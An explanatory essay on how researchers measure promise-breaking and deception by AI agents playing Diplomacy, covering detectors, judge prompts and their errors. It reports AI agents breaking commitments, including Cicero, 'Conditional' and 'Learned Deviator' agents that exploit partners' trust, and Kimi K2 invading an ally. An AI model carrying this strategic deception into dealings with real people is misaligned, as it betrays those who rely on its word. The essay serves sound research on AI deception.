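# Measuring betrayal by language-model agents: comparing what they promise with what they do

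## What is compared with what, and what counts as a broken promise?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then move their armies and fleets at the same time. Researchers now let language-model agents play it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, becomes an agent when software lets it act as well as talk. In Diplomacy that software, called the harness, describes the board to the model in text, passes its messages to the other players and turns its answers into moves. An agent might write to a neighbour that it will leave a border province alone, then submit a move into that province. Because the messages and moves are recorded, a researcher can count how often they conflict. The result is often called a betrayal rate. Whether that name is accurate depends on what the researcher compared and what counted as a promise.

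### The rules that matter here

Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the game's official rulebook, each player takes one of seven powers: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey. On the map, 34 provinces are supply centres. A power can keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, and wins by controlling 18. Russia begins with four centres and the other powers with three each, so no power can win without taking centres from other players. Luck plays no part once the players have drawn their powers.

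Each turn begins with a discussion in which players may say anything to anyone. No agreement is binding, even a written one. Every player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. Someone who relied on a false promise therefore finds out only after committing their own orders.

A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone unit cannot dislodge another lone unit. If two lone units try to enter the same empty province, both stay where they were, which players call a bounce. Another unit can give up its own move to support one of them, which then succeeds because it has the strength of two units against one. A unit can also support another player's unit.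 Players start with only three or four units each, so they badly want this support, which gives them a reason to talk.

Support also has to match the supported unit's move exactly. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich in its move to Silesia, but Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support is wasted and doesn't even help Munich defend itself. So a player who wants help has to reveal where a unit is going, and the helper has to write that same move into an order. This makes the game convenient for measuring promises, because a promise of support is easier to check than most promises outside games. "I will support your fleet into Sweden" corresponds to one line of orders, and a researcher can check whether the player wrote it.

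The versions for language models keep these rules. In *AI Diplomacy*, which the online publisher Every launched in 2025, each model could send up to five messages in a negotiation phase, to one player or to everybody, before submitting its secret orders. The benchmark games in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders.

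### The four records

A computer-run game can leave four records of each phase: the messages, a private log, the orders the players submitted, and the results after the game resolves conflicts between those orders. The engine, the program that applies the rules, produces all but the private log. The Python module *diplomacy.engine.game* stores these three separately for every phase and marks each unit's result with a code such as "bounce", "void" (for instance, support for a move that nobody ordered), "cut" (support that an attack interrupted) or "dislodged".

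The private log comes from the harness. Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, describes private diaries in which the models set out their goals and reflect on past moves and negotiations. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, also recorded players' private plans, in games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta published in 2022. They asked the human players to enter their planned moves before any talking began and took Cicero's plans from its internal record.

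The paper's example shows what each record adds. England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the neighbouring Skagerrak, and both border Sweden. England writes that it will support Germany into Sweden and suggests taking St Petersburg from Russia afterwards. Germany agrees, but then orders its fleet to attack Norway.

The messages contain an offer and an acceptance, with no hint of trouble. The original example has no diary, but one can imagine two different ones. In the first, Germany notes before answering that Norway is the real target because England's fleet will be busy supporting. In the second, Germany plans to go to Sweden and changes its mind after the last message has gone out. In both cases, England orders its fleet to support the Skagerrak fleet into Sweden, and Germany orders the Skagerrak fleet to Norway. England's support is void because the move it names never took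 place, and Germany's attack bounces, one unit against one, so both fleets stay where they were.

Someone looking only at the map would see no sign of any dealings between England and Germany that turn. The promise therefore has to be compared with the player's order rather than the result, which also depends on the other players' orders. If Germany had ordered the fleet to Sweden as agreed and Russia had sent an equally strong force there, Germany's fleet would have bounced, but Germany would still have kept its promise.

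Looking only at the outcome can also hide a broken promise. The rulebook describes a standoff in which a German army in Berlin and a Russian army in Warsaw both try to enter Silesia, and neither gets in. If Germany and Russia had promised each other to stay out, Silesia would be empty at the end of the turn, as agreed, even though both had broken their word by trying to enter.

Results are still worth recording because they show whether a broken promise did any damage. Sometimes two players agree to a bounce, in which both try to move to the same province so that neither gets it. In one of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues collected, Austria asks whether a bounce in the English Channel was planned. Even when a bounce is planned, each player has promised to order a move, so the promise should be compared with the order.

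Wongkamjan and colleagues also give a milder variant. In the same messages as before, Germany agrees to go to Sweden, but it moves to Denmark instead to defend itself against France, and doesn't tell England. The promised move is again missing from Germany's orders and England's support is again void, so a simple comparison of words with orders, which Wongkamjan and colleagues put into a formula, flags this case exactly as it flags the attack on Norway. We can tell from the orders that Germany didn't attack its partner this time, but not what it meant to do when it agreed.

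### Promise, lie, deception, betrayal

For measurement, a promise is a statement that commits the speaker to a later action that someone can check. Accepting a proposal must also count, because much of the talk in these games is one player suggesting something and the other replying "Sure". Wongkamjan and colleagues treat agreeing to a proposed action as equivalent to committing to it directly.

Much friendly talk doesn't meet this standard. "Lemme think about your idea", a line from their data, commits the speaker to nothing. If Italy answers an offer of alliance with "Of course!", it has committed itself to something, but no particular order would keep or break that commitment. Other promises are conditional. In another example, Italy told Turkey that it would retreat to Budapest if someone drove its army out of Serbia. If nobody does, Italy has no obligation under that promise.

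A promise is broken when the speaker's orders omit or contradict the promised action, whatever the reason. Under the rules, a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake, so a promise can be broken by accident. Duffy and colleagues found that the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders their models wrote. When a model produces an invalid order, their harness retries the request, and if that fails too, it substitutes a hold. A model that promised support but got the notation wrong can therefore break a promise it was trying to keep.

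A lie differs from a broken promise because it depends on what the speaker believes at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. A count based on this definition would exclude false statements that the speaker believes, but include lies that nobody believes and lies that turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, for example, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his interrogators, and the comrade happens to be there.

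(The traditional definition also requires the liar to take the listener for a person, which rules out lying to robots. Diplomacy players don't seem to feel bound by this. The people in the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues knew that a program was among their opponents, and they marked some of their messages to it as lies.)

Marsili's *Lying by promising* extends the traditional definition of lying to cover insincere promises, which aren't obviously lies because they concern the future. In Diplomacy, a player who says "I will move to Sweden" while planning to move to Norway misstates a present intention. Whether a promise is honest depends on the player's plan at the moment of speaking, so a player who means it but changes the plan an hour later has broken an honest promise.

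This happens with real players. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had people mark each message they sent as truthful or as a lie, because outsiders can't reliably know someone else's intentions. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method. In one of their games, Germany asks France to keep Burgundy clear. France agrees, marks the answer as truthful, and then moves into Burgundy. In another game, England says it is holding London, marks that as truthful, and sends its army from London to Edinburgh.

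Lies that contain no promise are just as easy to find. In Peskov and colleagues' study, one player told another "You, sir, are a terrific ally", and marked the message as a lie. The recipient believed it. No order on the board could have kept or broken that statement, so a method that compares promises with moves will miss the lie.

Deception is broader than lying because it covers any attempt to create a false belief in another player, including by saying true things. The encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, so she has not lied, but she went out with Valentino the night before and is plainly trying to mislead her boyfriend.

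In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify the ways language models mislead people, and they apply the same idea to promises. A model can make a false promise, keep quiet about an intention that conflicts with what it promised, or make a promise it can keep but that implies more than it says. Only the first requires a false statement. They prefer to define deception in general by its effect on the listener, as outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. They therefore don't have to settle whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. The drawback is that a model that keeps misreading the board and passes on its errors could qualify as deceptive without trying to deceive anyone.

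In the narrow sense, a betrayal is a broken promise that harms the player who relied on it. Duffy and colleagues use the word much more loosely. Their "betrayal rate" is the share of all promises that were broken, whether or not the breach was harmful or deliberate.

The four cases below, all invented and all using the fleets from the Sweden example, show how far these terms come apart.

| What happens | Broken promise? | Lie? | Deception? | Betrayal? |
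|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: Germany agrees to go to Sweden, means to, and writes "Denmark" by accident | Yes | No | No | Only if it hurts England |
| Lie about a third party: Germany tells England that Russia is about to attack Norway, and knows this to be untrue | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie whose speaker later does as promised: Germany agrees to go to Sweden while planning to attack Norway, then thinks better of it and orders Sweden | No | Yes | Yes | No |
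| True but misleading: England asks whether Germany has a deal with Russia, and Germany answers that Russia hasn't written all turn; they made the deal last turn | No | No | Yes | No |

A count of broken promises picks up only the first row, the one case where Germany did nothing underhand, and misses the other three. The count is still useful, because many broken promises are treacherous and because a broken promise affects the other players whatever the intent. Peskov and colleagues describe a Russia that failed to keep two promises in a row. The other players took its excuses and apologies for lies, and Russia was soon defeated. Their suspicion may have been reasonable, since, as Wongkamjan and colleagues remark, a traitor would also say "I typed my order wrong, sorry". But the count mainly measures unreliability, and it is evidence of dishonesty only when combined with further tests for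 intent.

The Denmark variant falls in between. Germany broke a promise, but it didn't lie if it meant to go to Sweden when it said so. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception, because England goes on believing in the move and may waste its support on it. If the definition requires an attempt to deceive, Germany deceived England only if it kept quiet so that England's fleet would stay busy, not if it simply forgot to write. Whether this is betrayal is also unclear, since England loses only one fleet's turn. Two careful people could therefore label this case differently without misreading it.

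### Precision and recall

Any person or program that matches promises with actions will get some cases wrong. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real broken promises, and recall is the share of real broken promises that get flagged. False alarms lower precision, while missed cases lower recall.

Wongkamjan and colleagues built a program that extracts promised moves from messages and checks whether they appear in the orders. They tested it against experts' hand labels for 4,792 messages. The experts found 28 broken promises. The program caught 20 of them and raised 19 false alarms, so its precision was 0.51 (20 of 39) and its recall was 0.71 (20 of 28).

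Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here because broken promises are so rare in this sample, about 6 in every 1,000 messages. The program labelled 99.4% of the messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get the same score.

False alarms raise the final rate and misses lower it, so they cancel only if there are equal numbers of each. In this sample, the program flagged 39 messages and the experts flagged 28, so a rate based on the program's output would be about 40% too high. With a different mix of errors, it could be too low.

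Wongkamjan and colleagues say the experts marked messages they considered lies, while the program checks for broken commitments. If the experts took "lie" strictly, some of the 19 false alarms may be promises that a player made honestly but later broke.

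## How were broken promises measured before language models did the judging?

The hard part of that program's job was working out what a player had promised in ordinary English. Earlier researchers had avoided this. One group ignored the messages and inferred betrayal from the moves. Another had its agents sign agreements that a computer could check, and a third asked players to say when they were lying. These methods are cleaner than reading messages, but each measures something slightly different from a broken promise.

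### Betrayal inferred from moves

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied whether people's language changes before they turn on an ally. Their data covered 249 games and 145,000 messages from two online Diplomacy platforms but did not record the players' private intentions, so they defined friendship and betrayal by the players' orders.

Ordering a unit to support another player's unit counts as friendly. Invading that player's territory or supporting one of their enemies counts as hostile. If both players order units into the same empty province, the moves count as neither, because the players may have agreed to block each other.

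Two players count as friends if they have at least two consecutive acts of support that the other side returned. The friendship must span at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between one act of support and the next. (A game year has two seasons, spring and fall, each with its own negotiations and orders.) A friendship that ends with at least two hostile acts counts as a betrayal. The player who commits the first hostile act is the betrayer, and the other is the victim. In the rare cases where both attack in the same season, both attacks count as betrayals.

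Suppose Austria and Turkey support each other through 1903 and into the spring of 1904. That fall Austria marches into Turkish-held Bulgaria, and the following spring Turkey attacks Austria in return. By the definition, Austria has betrayed Turkey. If Austria had attacked once and the two had gone back to supporting each other, the attack wouldn't count as a betrayal.

The team's released data, described in *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), contain 250 betrayals. The team matched each one with a friendship of about the same length, at about the same point in a game, that did not end in an attack. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for players who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Without the matching, a difference in language between friendships that ended in betrayal and those that lasted might only reflect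 how old the friendships were.

Niculae and colleagues then compared the messages sent before the last act of support, when the victim presumably suspected nothing. In one example of the pattern they found, Germany lays out a plan for the next two years, with support for Austria's armies. Austria replies "Sounds like a perfect plan!", thanks its "Bruder", and invades Germany straight afterwards. Future betrayers' messages were generally more positive than those of players in the matched friendships, and future victims used more planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter". Betrayers were also slightly more polite on average, though the difference was weak (p = 0.09), and their politeness dropped just before the break.

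These cues have little predictive power. A statistical model that used them to guess whether a season came from a friendship that ended in betrayal was right 57% of the time, while always guessing that the friendship would last would have been right 52% of the time. Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims themselves did no better than chance, but this follows from how they chose the cases. They included only relationships in which the victim was still cooperating, so a player who saw the attack coming and pulled out early was not counted as a victim.

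Anyone with the orders can apply this definition and get the same answer, but it doesn't mention promises. If Austria tells Turkey that their alliance is over and then attacks, it has still betrayed Turkey under this definition. England can promise France on the first turn to stay out of the English Channel and go there anyway without it counting as betrayal, because the two were never friends. Promising support and not giving it doesn't count either, because it isn't a hostile act. Other researchers can't easily fill this gap from the released dataset because, to protect the players' privacy, it gives features of each message, such as its length and politeness score, but not the text.

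### Contracts that a program can check

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of interpreting English by giving agents that were not language models a way to sign contracts about the coming turn. The agents, built at the AI company DeepMind, were neural networks that had learned to play Diplomacy without communication, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for winning.

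Call the set of all actions open to player $i$ this turn $A_i$, where one action is a complete set of orders for all the player's units. A contract $D$ between players $i$ and $j$ picks out the actions that each side may still take:

$$D = (R_i, R_j), \qquad R_i \subseteq A_i, \quad R_j \subseteq A_j$$

Player $i$ breaks the contract if it submits an action outside $R_i$, the set of actions the contract allows it. In the paper's example, a contract forbids Red's unit in the Ruhr to move to Burgundy and requires Red's unit in Piedmont to move to Marseilles. In return, Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Red can do what it likes with its other units. A program can check all this without error, so there is no need to measure precision and recall. The check works equally well for promises to do something and promises not to.

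Kramár and colleagues tried two kinds of contract. One is a general peace, which two agents enter for the turn if both propose it. It bars each side from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or helping anyone else do so. Human players mean something similar when they agree not to attack each other, but they rarely spell out what would count as an attack.

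The other kind of contract fixes every order that both sides will give. Each agent can propose one such contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if both choose the same contract. To decide what to propose, an agent simulates the next turn many times and estimates each side's chance of winning with and without the deal. It looks for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, a rule from game theory called the Nash bargaining solution. If one side gains nothing, the product is zero however much the other gains, so the agents tend to settle on deals that benefit both.

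The agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, but they had no choice about keeping their contracts. Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could sign a contract and ignore it.

The "Simple Deviator" in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) signs a contract and then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing. The "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, compares many of its own possible actions on that assumption, and takes the one with the best expected result. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

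Only the Conditional Deviator takes advantage of anyone's trust. The Simple Deviator gives the orders it would have given without a contract, and breaks the contract only when those orders happen to violate it. Counting breaches doesn't distinguish between the two, so we can't use even an exact count to learn why an agent broke an agreement.

Kramár and colleagues also built agents that respond to a breach. "Binary Negotiators" make no more deals with the offender for the rest of the game. "Sanctioning Agents" go further and try to make the offender lose. Instead of maximising their own chance of winning, $V_i$, they maximise

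$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_j$ is the offender's chance of winning and $\alpha$ sets how much the punishment matters. The researchers used $\alpha = 1$, so an agent will give up a percentage point of its own chances if this costs the offender more than a point. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

The "Learned Deviator" keeps all its contracts until it would gain enough by breaking one and the other players are too weak to retaliate much. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tuned these two thresholds to make it win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the contracts that fixed every order, and it won only 1% to 2% more often than its opponents.

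Bachrach and Kramár take this as evidence that sanctions encourage honesty. That seems right as far as it goes, although Kramár and colleagues add that punishing hurts the punisher too, so agents that keep learning might stop doing it. But the same result should make us careful about low breaking rates, because an agent that breaks one contract in 500 can still be one that nobody should trust near the end of a game. In the games where the Learned Deviator broke a peace contract, it did so on average at turn 82, and those games lasted 101 turns on average. It won 53% of these seven-player games, though part of that success must come from waiting until it was already strong.

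People don't negotiate this way. The contracts cover only two players and one turn, while people also make promises about next year, third parties and sharing the win. Researchers also can't apply the method afterwards to games that players negotiated in English.

### Asking the players

Orders and contracts don't show whether a player meant to keep a promise, so Peskov and colleagues had players label their own messages. All the messages in their 12 games went through a bot on the chat platform Discord, which held each one until its sender chose "truth" or "lie". The recipient then marked whether they believed it. There was no middle option, and players were to mark a message that mixed truth with lies as a lie.

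The researchers recruited players ranging from beginners to tournament veterans for games that could last a month. Players earned at least $40 for finishing, and whoever told the most successful lies in a game got another $10. Because the bonus gave players a reason to label harmless messages as lies, the researchers kept it small and monitored the games. They found no one abusing the system.

The players sent 17,289 messages and marked 842 of them, just under 5%, as lies. In the two games that the researchers set aside for testing their software, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies. In the nine games used to train it, recipients suspected 566 messages and senders marked 591 as lies, so recipients suspected lies about as often as senders told them, but they often suspected the wrong messages.

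Many of the lies were not about where a unit would go. In one game Italy became so strong that the other four surviving players joined forces against it. Italy told each of them that it would accept a five-way draw. They believed it and expected the game to end that year, but Italy went on the offensive and eliminated Austria. That year had the most lies of the game, yet comparing messages with orders would have found no broken promise, because accepting a draw isn't an order to a unit.

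In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 842 lies by type while building a detector that estimates what each side stands to gain from a proposal. They classed 286 as lies about moves, 28 as feigned trust or loyalty, 27 as false excuses, 24 as withholding information and 459 as "other". If this classification is right, a program that matches messages with orders would miss about two thirds of the lies, even if it interpreted every message correctly.

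The figure is rough because they sorted the lies by keyword. They counted a lie as being about moves if it contained a word such as "support", "move", "attack" or "hold". The categories also add up to 824, which leaves 18 lies unaccounted for. One lie includes the words "I'm covering Marseilles, Paris, and Belgium". That is a claim about what the player's units will do, but they classified it as withholding information because the message begins with "Not sure".

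The sample conversation on the dataset's web page, *Diplomacy* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), contains another case. Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey. Turkey suggests a "dmz" (demilitarised zone) in the Black Sea, which both would keep their units out of, and Russia agrees. Russia marked both its offer and its agreement as lies, and Turkey believed both. Neither message contains any of the keywords, so both would be classed as "other". That seems right for the offer of an alliance, but anyone could check the promise to stay out of the Black Sea against Russia's orders. The true share of checkable lies may therefore be higher than a third, though the keyword search could also count as checkable some lies that only mention a move in passing.

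### Turning messages into moves

The players in that study labeled thousands of messages, but hardly any other Diplomacy games have such labels. Measuring broken promises in unlabeled games requires a program that reads the messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues built one in 2024 for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and trained it on messages from Peskov and colleagues' games.

Before comparing a message with orders, their program translates it into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a standard notation for writing the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The graph has a node for each action or thing, and labelled links show who does what to what. Differently worded sentences with the same meaning should give the same graph. "I'm moving Sweden to Norway" and "my unit in Sweden is going to Norway" both become a move with an owner, a starting point and a destination, and that is easy to turn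 into an order.

People had to write such graphs by hand before a program could learn to. The annotators worked through 8,878 utterances, using a vocabulary that the researchers had extended with words such as "demilitarize" and abbreviations such as "SWE" for Sweden. They gave an empty graph to 4,412 utterances, about half, because these contained nothing about moves or alliances. Of the other 4,466, only 598 contained all the information needed. Another 3,306 lacked a unit's type, location or owner, and in the remaining 562 the speaker agreed to something without saying what it was.

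So only about one in seven or eight of the relevant utterances was complete. Players leave details out because they can all see the same map. If England has one fleet next to Sweden, "I will support you there" is clear. The annotators could also see the map, the season and the names of the sender and recipient, but a program given only the text lacks the context to fill in the missing details reliably.

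The researchers started from an existing AMR parser, a program that turns sentences into these graphs. They scored it with Smatch, which compares the program's graph with the human one and gives 100 for a perfect match. Without any training on Diplomacy, the parser scored 22.8. Training on the annotated messages raised this to 61.9. Giving the parser each message's sender and recipient raised it to 64.6, and encoding that information separately raised it to 65.4. Finally, the researchers replaced pronouns with country names and abbreviations with full names, which brought the score to 66.6. The parser still made many errors, and one wrong province is enough to make a kept promise look broken.

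The comparison with the orders is simple once the parser has done its work. Let $p$ be an action that one player has promised another, and let $O$ be the set of all the orders that the first player finally submits. The program reports a broken commitment whenever

$$p \notin O$$

In the Sweden example, $p$ is the German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and the program looks for that one move among Germany's orders.

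This formula doesn't use the plans that players entered before any talking began. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected those plans to measure persuasion. They count a player as persuaded if the player orders a move that another player suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. The plans would be a poor test of sincerity, since a player may change plans during the conversation and then make an honest promise based on the new one.

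### What the program found in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They knew that they were playing against a program but not which powers it controlled. Cicero won 20 of the games. In total, people and program exchanged 27,665 messages, and the detector flagged this many broken commitments:

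| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. This is plausible because Cicero chooses a set of moves first and then generates messages to fit them, so a message should usually match what Cicero plans to do at that moment.

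However, the table gives broken promises per message, not per promise, and Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, against about 107 for each person. If we divide the flagged promises by the number of players instead, most of the gap disappears, with people breaking about 1.4 each per game and Cicero about 1.3. Per-player figures are also imperfect, because a losing player has fewer units to make promises about. Even so, we can't tell from the table whether Cicero keeps a larger share of its promises or just sends more messages between them.

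About half of the program's flags in the expert check were wrong, or about 4 false alarms per 1,000 messages. That is high compared with the rate of 5.7 per 1,000 for Cicero's messages to itself. The published check also combines all senders. If the parser has more trouble with hurried human English than with Cicero's, parser error could account for some of the difference between humans and Cicero, and correcting for it would require separate error rates for each.

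The human players in these games suspected 14.4% of the messages they got from Cicero but only 7.1% of those from other people, although the program flagged people's messages about twice as often as Cicero's. The players' suspicions were unreliable, at least about each other. They suspected 162 messages from other humans, but only five of these were lies by the sender's own account. Senders had marked 45 messages to other humans as lies, so the recipients missed 40 of them.

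Some of the distrust of Cicero may have come from messages that made little sense. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee (2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, as saying that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage" and doesn't reflect what it is actually doing. This is hard to reconcile with a low rate of broken commitments, unless most of the mismatch is in messages the program doesn't check because they contain no specific promise. Researchers still disagree about how honest Cicero is.

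Cicero's messages were also less persuasive than people's. When people suggested a move to another person, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. But Cicero hardly needed to persuade anyone. In 180 further games that Cicero played against itself, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the most useful form of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

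People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies. That is about 5.3% of the messages they sent to the program, less than three times the rate of about 2.0% for messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because they divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other.

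The players' labels and the experts' labels barely overlap. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts marked 16, with only three messages in common. The two groups could both have labeled carefully and still disagreed. A player can mark a lie about friendship or a third party that doesn't show up in the orders, and an expert who knows the orders can mark a promise that the player made sincerely and then broke, as France did when it agreed to keep Burgundy clear. The two sets of labels mostly measure different things, so a detector that closely matched one set would have to differ from the other.

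### What the parser misses

The program checks individual moves, so it misses promises about relationships. In one of the 24 games, Austria, played by a person, deceived England after the two had talked about teaming up. No single order would break such an agreement, and the program flagged nothing. Wongkamjan and colleagues deliberately left out alliances. Detecting a broken one would require a program to track the relationship between two players over many turns, and they had no data to train it on.

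The program also misses promises that take several messages to make, because it looks back only as far as the previous message. It caught France's promise about Burgundy because "Yes, we can do that" came directly after Germany's request. But it missed an agreement between France and Germany to demilitarise their border, which they reached over a long conversation that also covered Norway, Belgium and Marseilles. No one message contained the whole agreement. When Germany then moved into the Ruhr, which was supposed to stay empty, the program didn't detect the broken promise.

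Short or conditional answers cause the opposite error. When a player replies "Sure", the parser sometimes outputs a move that nobody mentioned, and the program then reports a broken promise when the move doesn't appear in the orders. In one case, Italy promised to retreat if someone drove its army out of Serbia, and the parser turned this into "I will move to Serbia". Italy already had an army there, so it couldn't have kept that promise, but the program still flagged Italy for breaking it.

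Wongkamjan and colleagues accept that their rates are low because players often negotiate at length before agreeing on anything the program can classify. They also describe Cicero's messages as more transactional and say that the best human players rely more on building alliances, so the program may miss more of the promises people make. The true gap between people and Cicero could then be wider than the one in the table. Promises of neutrality, which often depend on this kind of loose understanding, are among the types that Duffy and colleagues later counted in games between language models.

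## How do language-model judges find promises and check them against orders?

A language model can read a loose agreement without first turning it into a graph, so it seems well suited to promises that the parser misses. The simplest way to use one is to ask it whether a message is deceptive. As a baseline for the detector in *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried this with a small open model, LLaMA 3.1-8B. It flagged nearly half of the messages, which is far too many if people mark only about one in twenty as a lie. The researchers therefore asked the model only to compare the moves in a message with the orders that Cicero predicted for its sender.

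Duffy and colleagues use two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to compare messages with the orders a player submitted. The finder (their "first judge") picks out promises from the messages, and the checker (their "second judge") labels each promise as kept or broken. Both run at a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that keeps a model's answers nearly the same from one run to the next.

What the finder accepts as a promise matters as much to the betrayal rate as anything the checker does afterwards.

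### Finding the promises

The finder's prompt, which Duffy and colleagues include in their appendix, contains all the messages from one phase. For each message, the finder returns a record with the exact words of any promise, its type, how specific it is, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation. The finder can therefore, in principle, use earlier messages from the phase to interpret "I'll support you there", whereas the parser could look back only one message.

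The finder labels each promise as one of four types. A promise is defensive if the speaker offers protection or agrees not to attack, offensive if it concerns a joint attack, and neutral if the speaker will stay out of a conflict. The fourth type, support, covers supporting another player's units and backing someone's diplomatic position, though diplomatic backing doesn't appear in anyone's orders. The types can be hard to tell apart. For example, "I'll keep out of Burgundy" could be defensive or neutral, so the rate of broken promises for each type depends on which label the finder picks.

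Duffy and colleagues tell the finder to count plain statements like "I will" and also phrases such as "Let's" and "We should", as implicit agreements. But these phrases are often only proposals. If France writes "Let's both stay out of Burgundy", Germany refuses, and France moves in, most players would say that France hasn't broken a promise. The pipeline could still record a promise and a breach. The prompt doesn't list simple acceptances such as "Sure", though GPT-4o may well count them anyway.

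The finder also has to count "future-oriented cooperation statements" as promises, which could include "I look forward to working with you". No particular order would break that statement, but the checker must still answer true or false because its answer format has no option for "can't tell". I can't estimate the size of these effects precisely, but vague friendliness will probably pass as kept in most cases and lower the rate of broken promises, while ignored proposals will probably raise it.

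Conditional promises count too. Suppose France tells Germany, "If you stay out of Burgundy, I'll support you into Belgium", but Germany goes to Burgundy anyway and France gives no support. France has kept its word, but the checker would need Germany's orders to work this out, and its instructions are to judge by the sender's actions. France also can't see Germany's orders when it writes its own, so it has to guess whether Germany will meet the condition. A wrong guess looks like bad faith, even to a perfect judge.

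The finder labels every promise as conditional, specific or general, so Duffy and colleagues could have reported a separate rate for specific promises. That would have avoided many of these problems, but they break their results down only by type.

### Checking them against the orders

The checker's instructions list three ways to break a promise: attacking after promising not to, supporting someone else's attack, and failing to act, for instance by not giving promised support. Counting inaction is reasonable, since a player who relied on the support goes without it whether the other player's unit did something else or nothing. But it treats the types of promise unequally, because a unit that does nothing keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support.

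Some of these models often order their units to hold, which means staying in place. Under the original prompts, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders were holds. A player that held with every unit on every turn would keep all its promises of neutrality and break all its promises of support, without having considered either.

As printed, the checker's prompt has slots only for the promises and the actions. It has no map, which matters more as a game goes on and territories change hands. Suppose France promises Germany in 1910 not to attack, then sends an army to Munich. Munich is German at the start of the game, but if Italy took it in 1908, France has kept its promise. The prompt doesn't show who owns Munich unless someone has added the owner's name to the list of actions. Similarly, the location meant in "I'll support you there" may be unclear if the prompt includes the promise without the conversation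 around it.

The checker also has to assign a motive to each broken promise from the same two inputs. It can choose "under pressure" (an immediate threat to survival), "opportunistic" (an unexpected advantage), "strategic" (part of a long-term plan) or "chaotic" (no strategic reason). To tell an opportunistic breach from a strategic one, we need to know when France formed its plan. The orders don't contain that, and the prompt leaves out France's private diary, where such a plan might appear, so the checker can only guess from the moves.

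Duffy and colleagues publish no totals for the motives, so these guesses don't affect their main results. But they also tell the checker to consider any severe pressure on the player when judging whether a promise was kept. If the checker treats pressure as an excuse, it will label some broken promises as kept.

Finally, the checker compares a promise only with the orders from the same phase. A promise about next spring may therefore look broken this fall because the promised move hasn't happened yet, and a promise to stay out of Burgundy for good counts as kept if France waits one turn before moving in.

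One of the clearest betrayals that Duffy and colleagues describe falls outside this window. In the fall of 1906, Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was playing France and demanded that Italy pull back two armies. In return, France promised to redirect an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied fully, but in the spring of 1908 France invaded it with the army it had moved to Tuscany. Because France had promised that move, a check of the 1906 orders would find the promise kept. The invasion came three sets of movement orders later, and the pipeline would detect it only if France had made Italy a new promise that spring.

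*Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies simulated communities of language-model agents, uses a longer window, with a judge that reads three days of logs at once. An agent commits betrayal if it expresses or accepts an alliance and later does something clearly harmful to its ally. The judge must quote the log for every case it reports, which makes its labels easier for a person to verify. This definition is also closer to what most people mean by betrayal, because a missing support order that hurts nobody wouldn't count. Still, a window of three turns would be too short to cover the period from the fall of 1906 to the spring of 1908.

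### One invented turn

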